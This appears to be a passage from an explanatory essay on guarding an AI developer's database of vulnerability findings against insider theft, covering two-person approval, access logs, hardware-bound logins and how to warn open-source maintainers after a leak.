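The drawback is that only the central team can see all the findings. Anthropic marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates of its other findings, and reviewers who each see one slice will miss many such duplicates. They would also struggle to notice the same mistake in many programs, which Anthropic's disclosure policy treats as a special case because all the affected maintainers need a warning before the flaw becomes public. Somebody must still administer the database. Schulte had been an administrator and Williams could see everything on his network, so it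 would be sensible to require two people to approve any copy of the full list, even though this would slow routine maintenance.

### Logs and logins

Logs of who opened which record let Mozilla describe its loss precisely and HackerOne identify a dishonest employee within a day. They can also set off an alarm during a theft. From May to November, the six outside firms together reviewed about 27 findings a day, or four or five each, so an account at one of the firms that opened 500 records in an afternoon would stand out.

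A patient thief would not set off an alarm for bulk reading. Ding copied Google's files for about a year, and somebody who opened ten extra records a day would have 3,650 in a year. Many legitimate programs also have to read in bulk, for example to look for duplicates, so the alarm would need exceptions, and a thief would try to use one of the exempt accounts. Logs are useful only if the developer keeps them long enough and the person reading them doesn't report to a suspect, as Trenchant's investigator did to Williams.

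A hardware-bound login ties an account to a physical device, such as a security key or a chip inside a laptop. The device holds a secret number that never leaves it. At each login the website sends a new random message, and the device uses the secret to produce a reply that nothing else could, so a stolen password is useless without the device. This would have stopped the Mozilla thief, who got in with a user's password. In the Mythos case, it would have made the API key harder to share, but it could not have stopped a contractor from misusing a device they were allowed to have.

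Hardware logins are easy for a security firm's staff but more awkward for volunteers around the world. Somebody who loses a device can't read an urgent report until the developer has checked who they are. If that check is too easy, an attacker can get in by pretending to have lost a device. Automated programs need a different way to log in, because they have no person to touch a key and often move between machines.

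### Warning maintainers after a theft

The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to patch the EternalBlue flaw a month before the leak, but F5 took 67 days to tell its customers what thieves had learned. An AI developer that discovered a theft would have to warn the people responsible for hundreds of projects. Anthropic's disclosure policy sets a target of seven days for fixing critical flaws that attackers are already using, with another seven if the maintainer needs them. It has no rule for flaws that thieves know about but have not yet used, although Anthropic reserves the right to change its deadlines in exceptional circumstances.

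Sending everything at once would be chaotic. In November Anthropic had about 32,900 unreported candidates. Spread evenly over the 680 projects that had already received reports, that would be 48 for each project, about as many as curl's maintainer had received from Anthropic in total. Many would be duplicates or mistakes. Good logs would let the developer start with the records the thief had opened. Without them it would have to guess, and it would be sensible to start with the flaws that outside firms had confirmed as serious, then report unconfirmed ones in the most widely used software.

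Volunteers who put aside other work to patch stolen flaws might waste their effort if the thief never used them, and patches written in a hurry are more likely to be wrong. Even Microsoft's SharePoint patch of July 2025 was incomplete. A warning to 680 projects would probably reach the press within days, which would give the thief a reason to use the best flaws before they were patched.
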